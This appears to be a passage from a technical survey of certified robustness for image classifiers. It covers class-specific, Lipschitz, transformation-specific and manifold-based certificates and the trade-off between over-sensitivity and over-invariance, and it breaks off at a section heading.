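Class-by-class certificates for norm balls existed years before the TOR-CM. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, used them to fill a complete matrix for MNIST, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.2.

For each digit and each wrong class, they calculated a lower limit on how far the true class's score stays ahead of the wrong class's score throughout the norm ball. If the limit is positive, the wrong class is unreachable. An exact calculation would take too long, so they used an approximation that allows for more outputs than the network can produce. Each unit in the network returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input can range from −1 to 3, the approximation replaces the bent line of possible outputs with a triangle that contains it. At an input of 0, the real output is 0,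 but the triangle allows anything up to 0.75. The extra outputs can make an unreachable class look reachable, but never the reverse.

The network had been trained for robustness and misclassified 3.39% of the unchanged test digits. For 13.80% of the digits, the method could not rule out every wrong class. The rate varied widely between pairs of classes, from only 0.26% for 1s that lacked a certificate against 9 to about 10% for the similar numerals 4 and 9. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the 10% figure. Its text gives 10% for 9s that might become 4s, while its results table gives 10.08% for 4s that might become 9s.

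These rates are upper limits. For a network not trained for robustness, every entry in the matrix was 100% because the method could not certify anything, but some digits may have been unable to reach some classes. A high entry may come from a weak classifier, a loose approximation or both, and a search could help to tell these causes apart.

Zhang and Evans then trained separate networks to resist particular changes in the predicted class, using a penalty that grows as the certified margin over a chosen class shrinks.

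| Move | Uncertified after general robustness training | Uncertified after training against this move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.92% | 0.31% |
| 6 to 5 | 3.55% | 0.42% |
| 4 to 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| Any other digit to 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |

In the last row, the number of digits without a certificate fell from 198 to 12. Accuracy on unchanged digits did not fall in any of these four cases. The method also worked on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the share of frogs without a certificate against "bird" fell from 19.9% to 1.2%. However, each colour value in those photographs could change by only 2/255.

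### Certificates against harmful mistakes

Xin and colleagues used randomized smoothing to extend this approach to larger networks and images. Their training method increases the certified radius against harmful classes, giving more weight to more harmful errors. They compared it with four standard training methods on CIFAR-10, for a vulnerable class and a Euclidean radius of 0.5. The table gives the share of images with a certificate against the harmful classes.

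| Wrong classes that matter | Best standard method | Training by Xin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.3% | 54.8% |
| Several chosen classes | 45.2% | 80.4% |
| One chosen class | 58.0% | 92.4% |

The classifier's accuracy over all ten classes was about 67%, while the 92.4% certified share in the last row covers only images of the vulnerable class. A misclassified image has a radius of zero, so it never counts as certified.

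A test on telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs is closer to real use. Xin and colleagues gave a missed malignant lesion ten times the weight of a false alarm. The certified figures below appear to cover only the malignant lesions.

| Training method | Overall accuracy | Malignant lesions found | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise training | 82.9% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
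| SmoothMix | 83.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| MACER | 82.7% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| Xin and colleagues | 83.2% | 41.3% | 34.4% |

The four classifiers have nearly the same accuracy because most of the lesions are benign. The one trained with SmoothMix missed almost every malignant lesion but had an accuracy of 83.1%. Training specifically to avoid missing malignant lesions helped a great deal, but the best classifier still missed 59% of them on unaltered photographs. The improvement must come from the training, because with only two classes the certified radius against the one wrong class equals the usual certified radius.

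### Current certified accuracy

Smoothing needs thousands of runs of the classifier for each input. A Lipschitz certificate needs only one and holds with certainty. A network's Lipschitz constant L limits how much its scores can change when the input changes. If the input moves by a Euclidean distance r, the list of scores moves by at most L × r. No change shorter than

radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2)

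can then alter the prediction. With L = 1 and scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the radius is 0.5/1.41 = 0.35.

A large lead in score guarantees little robustness if the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is large or unknown. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's top class led by 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 photograph, but a change of length 0.07 erased the lead. A network built to have a small L had a certified radius of 0.24.

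*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best results so far for Lipschitz certificates on several standard datasets. The table compares the paper's largest networks with BRONet, a leading network from 2025. Each certified figure is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies at the given Euclidean radius. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

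| Dataset | Network | Unchanged images | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
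| ImageNet | BRONet | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported | not reported |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported | not reported |

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt has more than seven times as many parameters as BRONet, but its lead shrinks from 5.5 points on unchanged images to 1.3 points at the largest radius. A separate ImageNet network, trained for a radius of 1, reached 22.4% certified accuracy but classified only 41.0% of the unchanged photographs correctly.

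Even a radius of 1 allows little visible change. A single colour value can change by its full range, or every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph can change by about 0.018.

On CIFAR-10, Lipschitz certificates also lead when each colour value may change by up to 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls them the unquestioned state of the art there, but at the smaller limit of 2/255 it compares its results with those of other certified training methods. The best robust accuracy measured with attacks on CIFAR-10 is 74%, according to Brau and colleagues. That figure can't be compared directly with the certified ones above, because the limit in the attacks applies to each colour value, while the limit in the table applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, about four times the largest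 CIFAR-10 radius in the table.

These certificates are also hard to extend to the transformers used in current language and vision-language models. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at comparable radii.

An error in the program can make a certificate false. Brau and colleagues describe a published program that certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits as robust at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. A common error is to use a method that approaches the Lipschitz constant from below. If the method stops at 1.6 when the true value is 2, the certified radius is 25% too large.

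### Why balls and tolerance regions seldom cover each other

A certificate for one region also holds in any region inside it, and anything a search finds in the inner region is also in the larger one. Neither rule helps much when two regions only partly overlap, as a norm ball and a tolerance region based on the XA-L0 penalty usually do. The table compares a Euclidean ball of radius 0.28 with the tolerance region at a budget of 120, using the same settings as the earlier calculations.

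| Change to a 28 × 28 digit | Euclidean length | Total XA-L0 cost | In the ball? | In the tolerance region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel changes by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| Every pixel shifts by 0.01 | 0.28 | about 1,500 | yes | no |
| A solid 4 × 4 block changes fully | 4 | 119 | no | yes |

The faint, even shift exceeds the budget by a factor of more than 12, while the easily visible block fits within it. A certificate for the ball therefore doesn't cover the block, and a search of the tolerance region doesn't include the even shift.

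A Euclidean ball of radius 0.078 fits inside the tolerance region, because every change of that length or less stays below the region's limit of 120. Any class that an attack reaches within the ball is therefore also reachable in the tolerance region. However, a certificate for the ball covers only a tiny part of the region.

A ball that contains the whole tolerance region must have a radius of at least 4. Certifying that radius by smoothing with 100,000 copies would require noise with a standard deviation above 1, which is more than the full range of a pixel. For some digits, no correct certificate of that radius can exist. Goodfellow's 7 is 3.21 from a real 9, so a ball of radius 4 around the 7 contains the 9, and a classifier that labels both digits correctly must change its prediction inside that ball.

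## Can certificates cover structured changes?

No useful norm ball is large enough to contain a region of large structured changes, so a certificate has to match the region's shape. This is easiest when a few numbers describe the change. For example, brightening a CIFAR-10 photograph by 0.4 of the full pixel range moves it a Euclidean distance of 22, which is 44 times the benchmark radius of 0.5. But a single number describes the brightness shift, so a certificate can measure distance by the size of that shift alone.

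### Transformations that compose exactly

*Transformation-Specific Smoothing* (TSS; Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) applies randomized smoothing to the parameters of a transformation. To certify a prediction against brightness changes, for example, it shifts the brightness of each copy of a photograph by a random amount instead of adding pixel noise.

The guarantee relies on the attacker's brightness change adding to the random ones. If an attacker brightens the photograph by 0.3 and the program then adds a random shift of 0.1, the result is the original brightened by 0.4, which the program could also have produced from the unaltered photograph. The attack therefore only moves the centre of the noise from 0 to 0.3, so the radius formula for ordinary smoothing still holds, with the size of the brightness shift in place of Euclidean length. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of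 0.2 and the top class has 98% of the votes, no shift smaller than 0.41 in either direction can change the smoothed prediction.

Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other setting:

t(t(x, α), β) = t(x, γ), where γ depends only on α and β.

Several common changes qualify:

- **Brightness.** The two shifts add up.
- **Gaussian blur.** The squares of the blur radii add up, so a blur of radius 3 followed by one of radius 4 equals a single blur of radius 5.
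- **Shifts by whole pixels.** The distances add up if a mirror image of the picture fills the gap at the edge. With black filling they don't, but the number of possible shifts is small enough to try them all.
- **Brightness with contrast.** Doubling the contrast and then adding 0.2 equals adding 0.1 and then doubling the contrast. The settings don't simply add up, so the proof needs an extra correction.

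The best noise depends on the transformation. Blur can only increase, so Li and colleagues draw random blurs from an exponential distribution, which has no negative values. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the top class gets 99% of the votes, exponential noise certifies a change of 3.9, compared with 2.3 for normally distributed noise.

Li and colleagues report whether the prediction can change, but not which classes it can change to. For brightness, one could work this out from the same votes using Xin and colleagues' class-by-class radius. If a rival class in the example above had only 0.1% of the votes, the prediction could not change to that class at any shift below 0.51.

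### Rotation and scaling

A rotated picture rarely lines up with the pixel grid, so the program blends neighbouring pixels to redraw it. Rotating by 15 degrees twice blends the pixels twice, and the result differs slightly from a single rotation of 30 degrees. The composition rule therefore fails for rotation, and it also fails for scaling.

Li and colleagues get around this by certifying many sample angles and proving that no angle between them is far from a sample:

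1. Rotate the picture by N evenly spaced angles across the allowed range.
2. For each rotated picture, use ordinary pixel noise to find a certified Euclidean radius. The predicted class must be the same every time. Call the smallest radius R.
3. Find an upper limit M on the Euclidean distance from any allowed rotation to the nearest sample.
4. If M is less than R, the certificate covers the whole range.

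This method covers the thin curve of rotated copies with overlapping balls. A classifier that mislabels a 4 as a 9 only between 21.2 and 21.4 degrees of rotation could pass a test at every whole degree, but it would fail this one because the balls leave no gap.

Li and colleagues can't measure every angle in the third step either, so they measure the distance at n further angles between each pair of samples. They cover the remaining gaps with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the squared distance can change with the angle. These measurements are fast because they don't involve the classifier. With N = 556 and n = 200, they took under two seconds per CIFAR-10 photograph. Without the further angles, the same precision would require running the smoothed classifier on about 111,000 rotated pictures instead of 556.

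Running the classifier still takes most of the time, since each sample angle can need up to 10,000 noisy copies. The program saves time by going to the next angle as soon as a radius is clearly larger than M, and by stopping at the first angle that fails. A full certificate usually took less than 200 seconds on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet.

### How much accuracy the certificates guarantee

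The table gives results for 500 test images per dataset, and each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. The last two columns show accuracy against attacks that searched the same range of changes.

| Change | Dataset | Certified accuracy | Smoothed classifier under attack | Ordinary classifier under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 87.4% | 42.6% |
| Brightness, ±40% | ImageNet | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
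| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | ImageNet | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur, radius up to 6 | ImageNet | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Rotation, ±50° | MNIST | 97.4% | 98.2% | 11.0% |
| Rotation, ±30° | CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| Rotation, ±30° | ImageNet | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | ImageNet | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness and blur, the certified accuracy is within one percentage point of the accuracy under attack, so the certificates are almost as tight as possible. The gap is wider for rotation and scaling, where the method also has to account for angles or sizes between the sampled ones.

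When ImageNet images were scaled, the ordinary classifier kept 49.8% accuracy under attack, more than the smoothed one, because training with noise had already made the smoothed classifier less accurate. A stronger attack might lower that figure, but no attack covered by the certificates can reduce the smoothed classifier's accuracy below 26.4%, apart from the small chance of error in each certificate.

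A certificate for exact rotations does not cover a picture that someone rotates and then alters slightly, for instance by compressing the file. Li and colleagues therefore also certified combinations of changes. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.2% for rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with brightness changes of up to 20% and any further change of Euclidean length up to 0.05. Attacks reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy to 0.4%.

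### Deterministic certificates

Deterministic methods certify the original network instead of a smoothed version, with no risk of sampling error. The best-known one for rotations and similar changes is DeepG (Balunović et al., 2019). *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains that DeepG takes a range of settings, such as rotation angles, and constructs a simpler set of images that contains every transformed version of the input. It then passes this set to DeepPoly, a general verifier that works with linear limits on the pixels.

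Keeping the set small is difficult. As a digit turns, the pixels on one side of a stroke get darker while those on the other side get lighter. A method that records only the range of each pixel also allows images in which both sides darken, although no rotation produces them. If the network misclassifies one of these images, the certificate fails. Linear constraints that relate the pixels to one another can exclude many of them.

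Li and colleagues compared their method with DeepG and with a method that uses only separate ranges. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Change | Separate pixel ranges | DeepG | Transformation-Specific Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, ±10° | 20.2% | 62.5% | 70.6% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 0.0% | 10.6% | 63.6% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 58.8% |

DeepG came close for small rotations but certified little beyond them. It might have certified more with more time, since Li and colleagues limited the other methods to 1,000 seconds per image. None of the deterministic methods could handle ImageNet.

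In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present Super-DeepG, which tightens the linear limits and runs on graphics processors. It covers rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts, and they report that it is more precise and more efficient than earlier methods. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) applies the deterministic approach to homographies, which describe how a flat surface such as a road sign looks from different camera positions.

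*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) extends certificates to whole scenes viewed by systems that steer by camera, where several objects may move in different ways at once. It also notes that Semantify-NN, an earlier method that builds the transformation into the network as extra layers, often gives bounds too loose to be useful.

### Fitting the region to neighbouring data

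All these methods need a formula for the change, and there is none for the ways in which one face differs from another. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, take the shape of the region from similar examples instead. For an input x, the method works as follows:

1. Find the 500 training examples closest to x in Euclidean distance.
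2. Calculate their covariance, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. From this, find the principal directions, along which the neighbours vary independently, and the variance λ along each.
3. Add random noise to x with a standard deviation of σ√λ along each direction, so that the noise is large where the neighbours differ a lot and small where they differ little.
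4. Run the classifier on many noisy copies and find a lower limit pA on the top class's share of the votes.

The noise is uneven, so the usual certificate doesn't apply directly. Niazi and colleagues fix this with a change of coordinates called whitening, which divides the distance along each direction by √λ. In the new coordinates, the noise has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, and the usual certificate gives a ball of radius r = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). Converting back to the original coordinates stretches the ball into an ellipsoid that extends r√λ along each direction. In the terms used for tolerance regions, the cost of a change is

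cost(x′, x) = √(c₁²/λ₁ + … + cₘ²/λₘ),

where cⱼ is the distance moved along direction j, and the budget is r.

Suppose that among applicants similar to a given borrower, income and credit limit mostly rise or fall together. With both amounts in thousands of dollars, the standard deviation is 3 in that direction and 0.5 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. Raising both amounts by 2 moves the application a distance of 2.83, which is 2.83/3 = 0.94 standard deviations. Raising income by 2 and cutting the credit limit by 2 moves it the same distance, but that is 2.83/0.5 = 5.66 standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 97.7%, r is 1, so the certificate covers the first change but not the second. The XA-L0 penalty would treat the two changes alike.

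### Testing the result on faces

Niazi and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that detects smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. At σ = 0.5, the method correctly classified and certified 92% of the test photographs, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing, which spreads the noise evenly over all pixels.

Much of this difference comes from the amount of noise. At the same σ, even noise has a typical length of 194 and fitted noise only 30, because fitted noise is confined to 500 of about 150,000 directions. In an appendix, Niazi and colleagues repeat the comparison with noise of equal length, and also test noise of that length spread equally over the 500 directions.

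| σ | Even noise | Even noise, same length as the fitted noise | Equal noise in the 500 directions, same length | Fitted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 45% | 47% | 82% | 86% |

At σ = 0.5, equalising the length of the noise reduces the lead from 46 points to 11. Most of the remaining lead comes from restricting the noise to the 500 directions. Scaling it by the variance adds only two points, or two of the 100 test photographs. At σ = 1.0, the fitted noise keeps a lead of 39 points over even noise of the same length, so length doesn't explain the whole advantage, but the size of the advantage depends on how much noise one adds.

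The 45% is also less meaningful than it looks, because under heavy even noise the smoothed classifier predicted "no smile" for almost every photograph, which was enough to score roughly 45%. Its certificates were valid, but only because its prediction no longer depended on the face.

Certified accuracy here counts a photograph if it has a certificate of any size. The 92% therefore can't be compared with the LipNeXt results, which count only photographs certified to a stated radius.

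The ellipsoid also has no thickness outside the 500 directions, so changing a single pixel would almost certainly take a photograph out of it. Every change it covers is a blend of the differences between neighbouring photographs. Such blends can look natural when the faces are aligned, as they are in CelebA, but they can't represent an object that moves across the picture. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge that handling ordinary photographs would take further work for this reason.

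Some of the blends may also change the correct answer. Niazi and colleagues note that the fitted noise altered smiles and opened or closed mouths. If a change turns a smile into a neutral expression, a smile detector certified for that change is guaranteed to keep predicting a smile, which is now wrong.

### Noise fixed at the original input

The guarantee also requires the noise added to x and to a changed input z to have the same shape, estimated from the neighbours of x. But a system that received only z would estimate the shape from the neighbours of z and get a different result. It would then use a slightly different smoothed classifier, which the certificate doesn't cover.

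Niazi and colleagues state this condition and cite a 2022 result by Súkeník and others that input-dependent noise can invalidate a certificate unless the noise varies slowly. They also prove that the estimated ellipsoid approaches an ideal one as the number of neighbours grows, provided the neighbours stay close to x. This shows that the shape describes the local data well, but the shape must still stay fixed.

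The certificate is therefore better suited to auditing than to defence, because the noise has to be fixed using the original image. An auditor who starts from a known photograph can do this and then check which changes would alter the prediction. A security camera may receive an image that someone has already altered, so it has no original to use for fixing the noise.

### Generator codes and attribute flips

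Smoothing can also certify changes to an image generator's code if we treat the generator and the classifier as a single classifier, as Swain and colleagues did. Adding noise to the code then gives a certified radius in the code's own units. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this method, and another for attribute flips, to compare an ordinary image network with a concept bottleneck model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named attributes, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predicts the class from those attributes alone.

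For attribute flips, the program flips each attribute at random with a small probability ρ, generates the image and counts the votes over many such images. Suppose ρ is 10% and an attacker flips one attribute. Before the attack, 90% of the random copies had that attribute in its original state and 10% had it flipped. After the attack, the proportions are reversed, so the copies that used to be rare now account for most of the votes.

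If the top class had 96% of the votes before the attack, then in the worst case all the missing votes came from the rare copies, and the class won only 60% of those copies and all of the others. The attack raises the proportion of these once-rare copies from 10% to 90%, so the class's share would fall to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 100% = 64%, still a majority. If it had started with 94% of the votes, its share could fall to 46%. A certificate against a single flip therefore requires about 94.4% of the votes at this setting, if one rival takes the rest.

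That is a demanding standard. Zhang and colleagues used 15 attributes for photographs of 200 bird species. With ρ at 10%, 79% of the random copies contain at least one flip. The table shows their results on these photographs. Higher figures are better in every test except the random changes, where lower figures are better.

| Test | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed by random moves in the code, size 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% |
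| Predictions changed by one random attribute flip | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| Accuracy under an attack on the code, limit 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Accuracy under an attack on the attributes, limit 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |
| Average certified radius in the code, σ = 0.1 | 0.103 | 0.092 |
| Average number of attribute flips certified, ρ = 10% | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The ordinary network did slightly better under random changes, though only the difference at five attribute flips was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It also did better on the certificates for the code. But the concept bottleneck model did almost three times as well under a deliberate attack on the code. It did worse under an attack on the attributes, and the gap was wider with a smaller limit of 0.01, at 60.5% against 72.0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck filters out some irrelevant variation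 in the code but gives an attacker a new target in the attributes.

The attacks and certificates probably cover regions of very different sizes. With the lightest noise, the smoothed ordinary network had an average certified radius of 0.023 and kept the expected label for 96% of the images. An attack on the code with a limit of 0.01 reduced a smoothed version to 33.5%. These results can both hold if the attack's limit applies to each number in the code separately. In a code of 512 numbers, the usual size for the bird generator, changing every number by 0.01 gives a Euclidean length of 0.23, ten times the certified radius. The conflicting rankings may then both be correct, since one classifier can do better near the original code and the other farther away.

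Almost no image had an attribute certificate, so the certificates hardly distinguish the two models. With so few attributes, a certificate may be unnecessary. Flipping up to three of the 15 attributes gives only 576 images, fewer than the 1,000 random copies used for each certificate. Running the original classifier on all 576 would show exactly which classes are reachable, much as Kothari and colleagues did for loan applicants.

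### How averages and class choice affect the comparison

The average number of certified flips can also mislead, because it includes only the images that the smoothed classifier gets right. Zhang and colleagues tested the ordinary network on a separate set of 400 generated bird images with ten attributes. As ρ rose from 5% to 30%, the average rose from 0.01 to 0.22 flips, while the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 12.5%. The share of all images with a certificate for at least one flip rose only from 1.25% to 1.75%.

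The results also depend on the choice of classes. On RIVAL-10, a set of everyday objects and animals in ten classes, both models were so stable that the tests showed little difference between them. Zhang and colleagues then added ten more classes. When these resembled the original ones, the concept bottleneck model averaged more certified flips at ρ = 10% than the ordinary network (0.91 against 0.83). When they were dissimilar, the ordinary network averaged more (0.96 against 0.90).

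All these comparisons use generated images on which the two models agree, and they treat the shared prediction as the correct label. Both models therefore start with perfect scores, which makes the comparison fair in that respect. But it excludes images on which the models disagree, many of which are likely near a decision boundary, and it counts shared mistakes as correct. Zhang and colleagues caution that real photographs may give different results.

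### Voting over generated views without a certificate

A vote over structured changes can be a strong defence without providing a guarantee. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies such a vote to radar images of military vehicles. A vehicle's appearance on radar depends strongly on the angle of view, so the researchers trained a generator to produce the same vehicle from other angles. Their program generates several random views, classifies each one and takes a vote.

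With ten views, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 90.0% to 94.7%. A standard pixel attack reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%, but the vote was still right 94.2% of the time, compared with at most 20.6% for ordinary smoothing. Under an attack that imitates three extra radar reflections on the vehicle, the vote raised accuracy from 30.5% to 85.6%.

These figures measure success against particular attacks. A certificate would need a limit on how much an altered input can change the generator's views. Exact composition provides such a limit for brightness, but a neural generator has no comparable rule. An attacker who targets the generator might make most of the views show the wrong vehicle.

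### What each guarantee assumes

Each certificate is a proof about a mathematical model of the change, so it applies to real changes only as far as the model is accurate. For example, if a camera clips bright areas to pure white, brightening a photograph and then darkening it no longer restores the original, and the composition rule for brightness fails.

| Certificate | What it assumes about the change | Which classifier it covers |
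|---|---|---|
| Smoothing over brightness, blur or shifts | Two changes in a row equal one change of the same kind | The smoothed one |
| Smoothing for rotation and scaling | The picture is redrawn with a known blending formula; for rotation, everything outside a central disc is black | The smoothed one |
| DeepG and its successors | A known formula gives every pixel, and the simpler set contains every transformed image | The original one |
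| Randomized Manifold Smoothing | The change is a blend of differences between neighbours, and the noise keeps the shape estimated at the original | A smoothed one specific to that input |
| Smoothing over a generator's code | Small moves in the code represent the changes of interest, and the input has a code | The generator and classifier together, smoothed |
| Smoothing over attribute flips | Flipping an attribute in the generator changes that attribute in the image and nothing else | The generator and classifier together, smoothed |

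The proofs behind the two generator certificates hold even if the generator makes unintended changes to the image. If flipping "red wings" also changes the shape of the beak, the certificate still guarantees a stable prediction for the images the generator produces, but not for a real bird that differs only in its wings.

None of these methods certifies the XA-L0 tolerance region of Kuriabov and colleagues. That region allows a compact edit anywhere in the picture, so no short list of parameters describes it, and it isn't an ellipsoid.

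## When is a changed prediction a mistake?

A certificate that a prediction will stay the same helps only if the correct answer also stays the same. The correct answer changes when, for example, an edit removes the smile that a certified detector is meant to find. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue that classifiers fail both by reacting to changes that don't affect the correct answer and by ignoring changes that do.

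### Over-sensitivity and over-invariance

To tell these failures apart, Tramèr and colleagues assume a labelling oracle, which gives the true class of any input or reports that it has none. For handwritten digits the oracle is in practice a panel of people, and an illegible scribble has no class. Suppose someone edits a handwritten 4:

| What the edited image really shows | Classifier still predicts 4 | Classifier now predicts 9 |
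|---|---|---|
| A 4 | correct | over-sensitive |
| A 9 | over-invariant | correct |
| No clear digit | no right answer exists | no right answer exists |

Ordinary adversarial examples are over-sensitive errors, but the usual test checks only whether the prediction changes when the input is changed within a set limit, on the assumption that the true class stays the same. The same limit must apply to over-invariant errors. Without it, they would be trivial to find, because any 8 that the classifier mistakes for a 3 could count as a heavily edited 3.

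Jacobsen and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives the same answer for every input is perfectly stable and useless. The vulnerability score γv would not reveal this problem. In the digit comparison by Kuriabov and colleagues, which uses ten images per digit, a program that always answered "4" would let 90 of the 100 images reach one wrong class each. Its γv would be 0.09 at every budget, better than the scores of their neural network and logistic regression at any budget. Their other score, γa, would reveal the problem, since only 10% of the images could reach their true class.

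An accurate classifier can also be over-invariant, and in that case neither score reveals it. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a digit classifier that first sets every pixel with more than 50% ink to full ink and every other pixel to background, so most small pixel changes have no effect on it. But someone could turn a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes at 49% ink. People would read the result as a 4, but the classifier would erase the new strokes and still predict 1.

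A test for one kind of error can miss the other. In another of their examples, the classes are two nested spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier estimates a point's distance from the centre using 490 coordinates and ignores the other ten, yet it is nearly 100% accurate on test points. Moving a point around the outer sphere so that the ignored coordinates account for more of its distance from the centre makes the classifier place it on the inner sphere. Moving a point from the inner sphere to the outer one along the ignored coordinates doesn't change the prediction. A search for over-sensitive errors therefore finds them only on the outer sphere, and a search for over-invariant errors finds them only on the inner one.

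### Why a simple distance can't prevent both errors

Tramèr and colleagues made two edits to a photograph of a goldfinch, each with a Euclidean length of 19. One replaced the bird with a pineapple, and the other added random noise that is hard to see. A classifier that is stable against every change of that length will call the pineapple a goldfinch. If it is stable only against shorter changes, it may misclassify the noisy goldfinch, so no choice of maximum length rules out both errors.

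They trace the problem to the distance. A distance is aligned with the oracle if every input of the same class as x is closer to x than any input of another class:

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever x₁ has the true class of x and x₂ has a different one.

Euclidean length fails this test on the goldfinch. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. The proof has two halves:

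- Suppose we have an aligned distance for digits. Store one example of each digit, and give any new image the label of the closest stored example. If the new image is a 4, the stored 4 must be closer than the other nine, so this nearest-neighbour classifier never makes a mistake.
- Suppose instead that we have a perfect classifier. Set the distance between two images to 0 if it gives them the same label and to 1 otherwise. That distance is aligned.

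The lemma rules out an easy route to a perfect distance, but a tolerance region doesn't need one. It only has to exclude changes of true class, and a small enough norm ball does so, though it also excludes many harmless changes. The problem also doesn't arise when the allowed changes can't affect the class, as when a fraudster switches phones. The lemma does suggest a limit on measures like Projected Displacement, which scores a change by how far it moves the input towards labelled images of other classes. Such a measure is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier, so its regions are only as good as that classifier's predictions.

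### What people saw in edited digits

To find out how often class changes fit inside the usual limits, Tramèr and colleagues edited 100 MNIST test digits without consulting any classifier:

1. For each test digit, they rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits, and picked the version closest to the test digit.
2. To change only a few pixels, they sorted the largest differences between the two images into clusters and copied some of the clusters into the test digit. An image generator helped to pick the most convincing result.
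3. To limit the change to each pixel instead, they blended the test digit towards the chosen image as far as the limit allowed.

One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unedited. An edit counted as a change of class if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Edits | Limit on the change | Edits that changed people's label |
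|---|---|---|
| Automatic | few pixels | 55% |
| Automatic | 0.3 per pixel | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 per pixel | 26% |
| Automatic | 0.4 per pixel | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 per pixel | 88% |

The successful few-pixel edits changed 25.9 pixels on average. People agreed on the original label for 34 of the 100 digits in this group and didn't agree on a label for the rest. They were unanimous about 98 of 100 unedited digits, so careless labelling can't explain the disagreement.

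Tramèr and colleagues then tested a published network with a certificate, a proof that it gives at least 87% of the test digits their original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the automatic edits at that limit, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only about 60% of the time (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). On the hand-made edits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it only covers keeping the original label, and people often gave the edited images a different one.

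Other defences showed the same weakness. The middle column of the next table gives accuracy against the original labels under a search that may change 25 pixels. The last column gives how often the network's prediction matched the new label when a few-pixel edit changed the label people gave the image.

| Network | Keeps the original label under attack | Agrees with people's new label |
|---|---|---|
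| Ordinary training | 0% | 80% |
| Trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel | 0% | 56% |
| ABS, a published defence | 43% | 58% |
| Binary-ABS, a variant of ABS | 63% | 47% |
| Defence designed for few-pixel changes | 45% | 38% |
| Trained against Euclidean changes of up to 2 | 40% | 27% |

The ordinary network looks worst by the usual measure but best by the other. The two columns aren't exact opposites, and the last is based on a few dozen images, but every defended network did worse than the ordinary one on edits that really changed the digit. Training against larger per-pixel changes steadily worsened over-invariance, and the effect was already visible at limits below 0.1. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training helped, but not enough to match the ordinary network.

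These networks do well on ordinary test digits because MNIST is so tidy. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of inked pixels, which is a fairly good guide to whether an MNIST digit is an 8 but a poor guide for numerals in general. A network can rely on such a feature, resist large changes and still score well if the test digits are tidy too.

### The same trade-off in photographs, text and graphs

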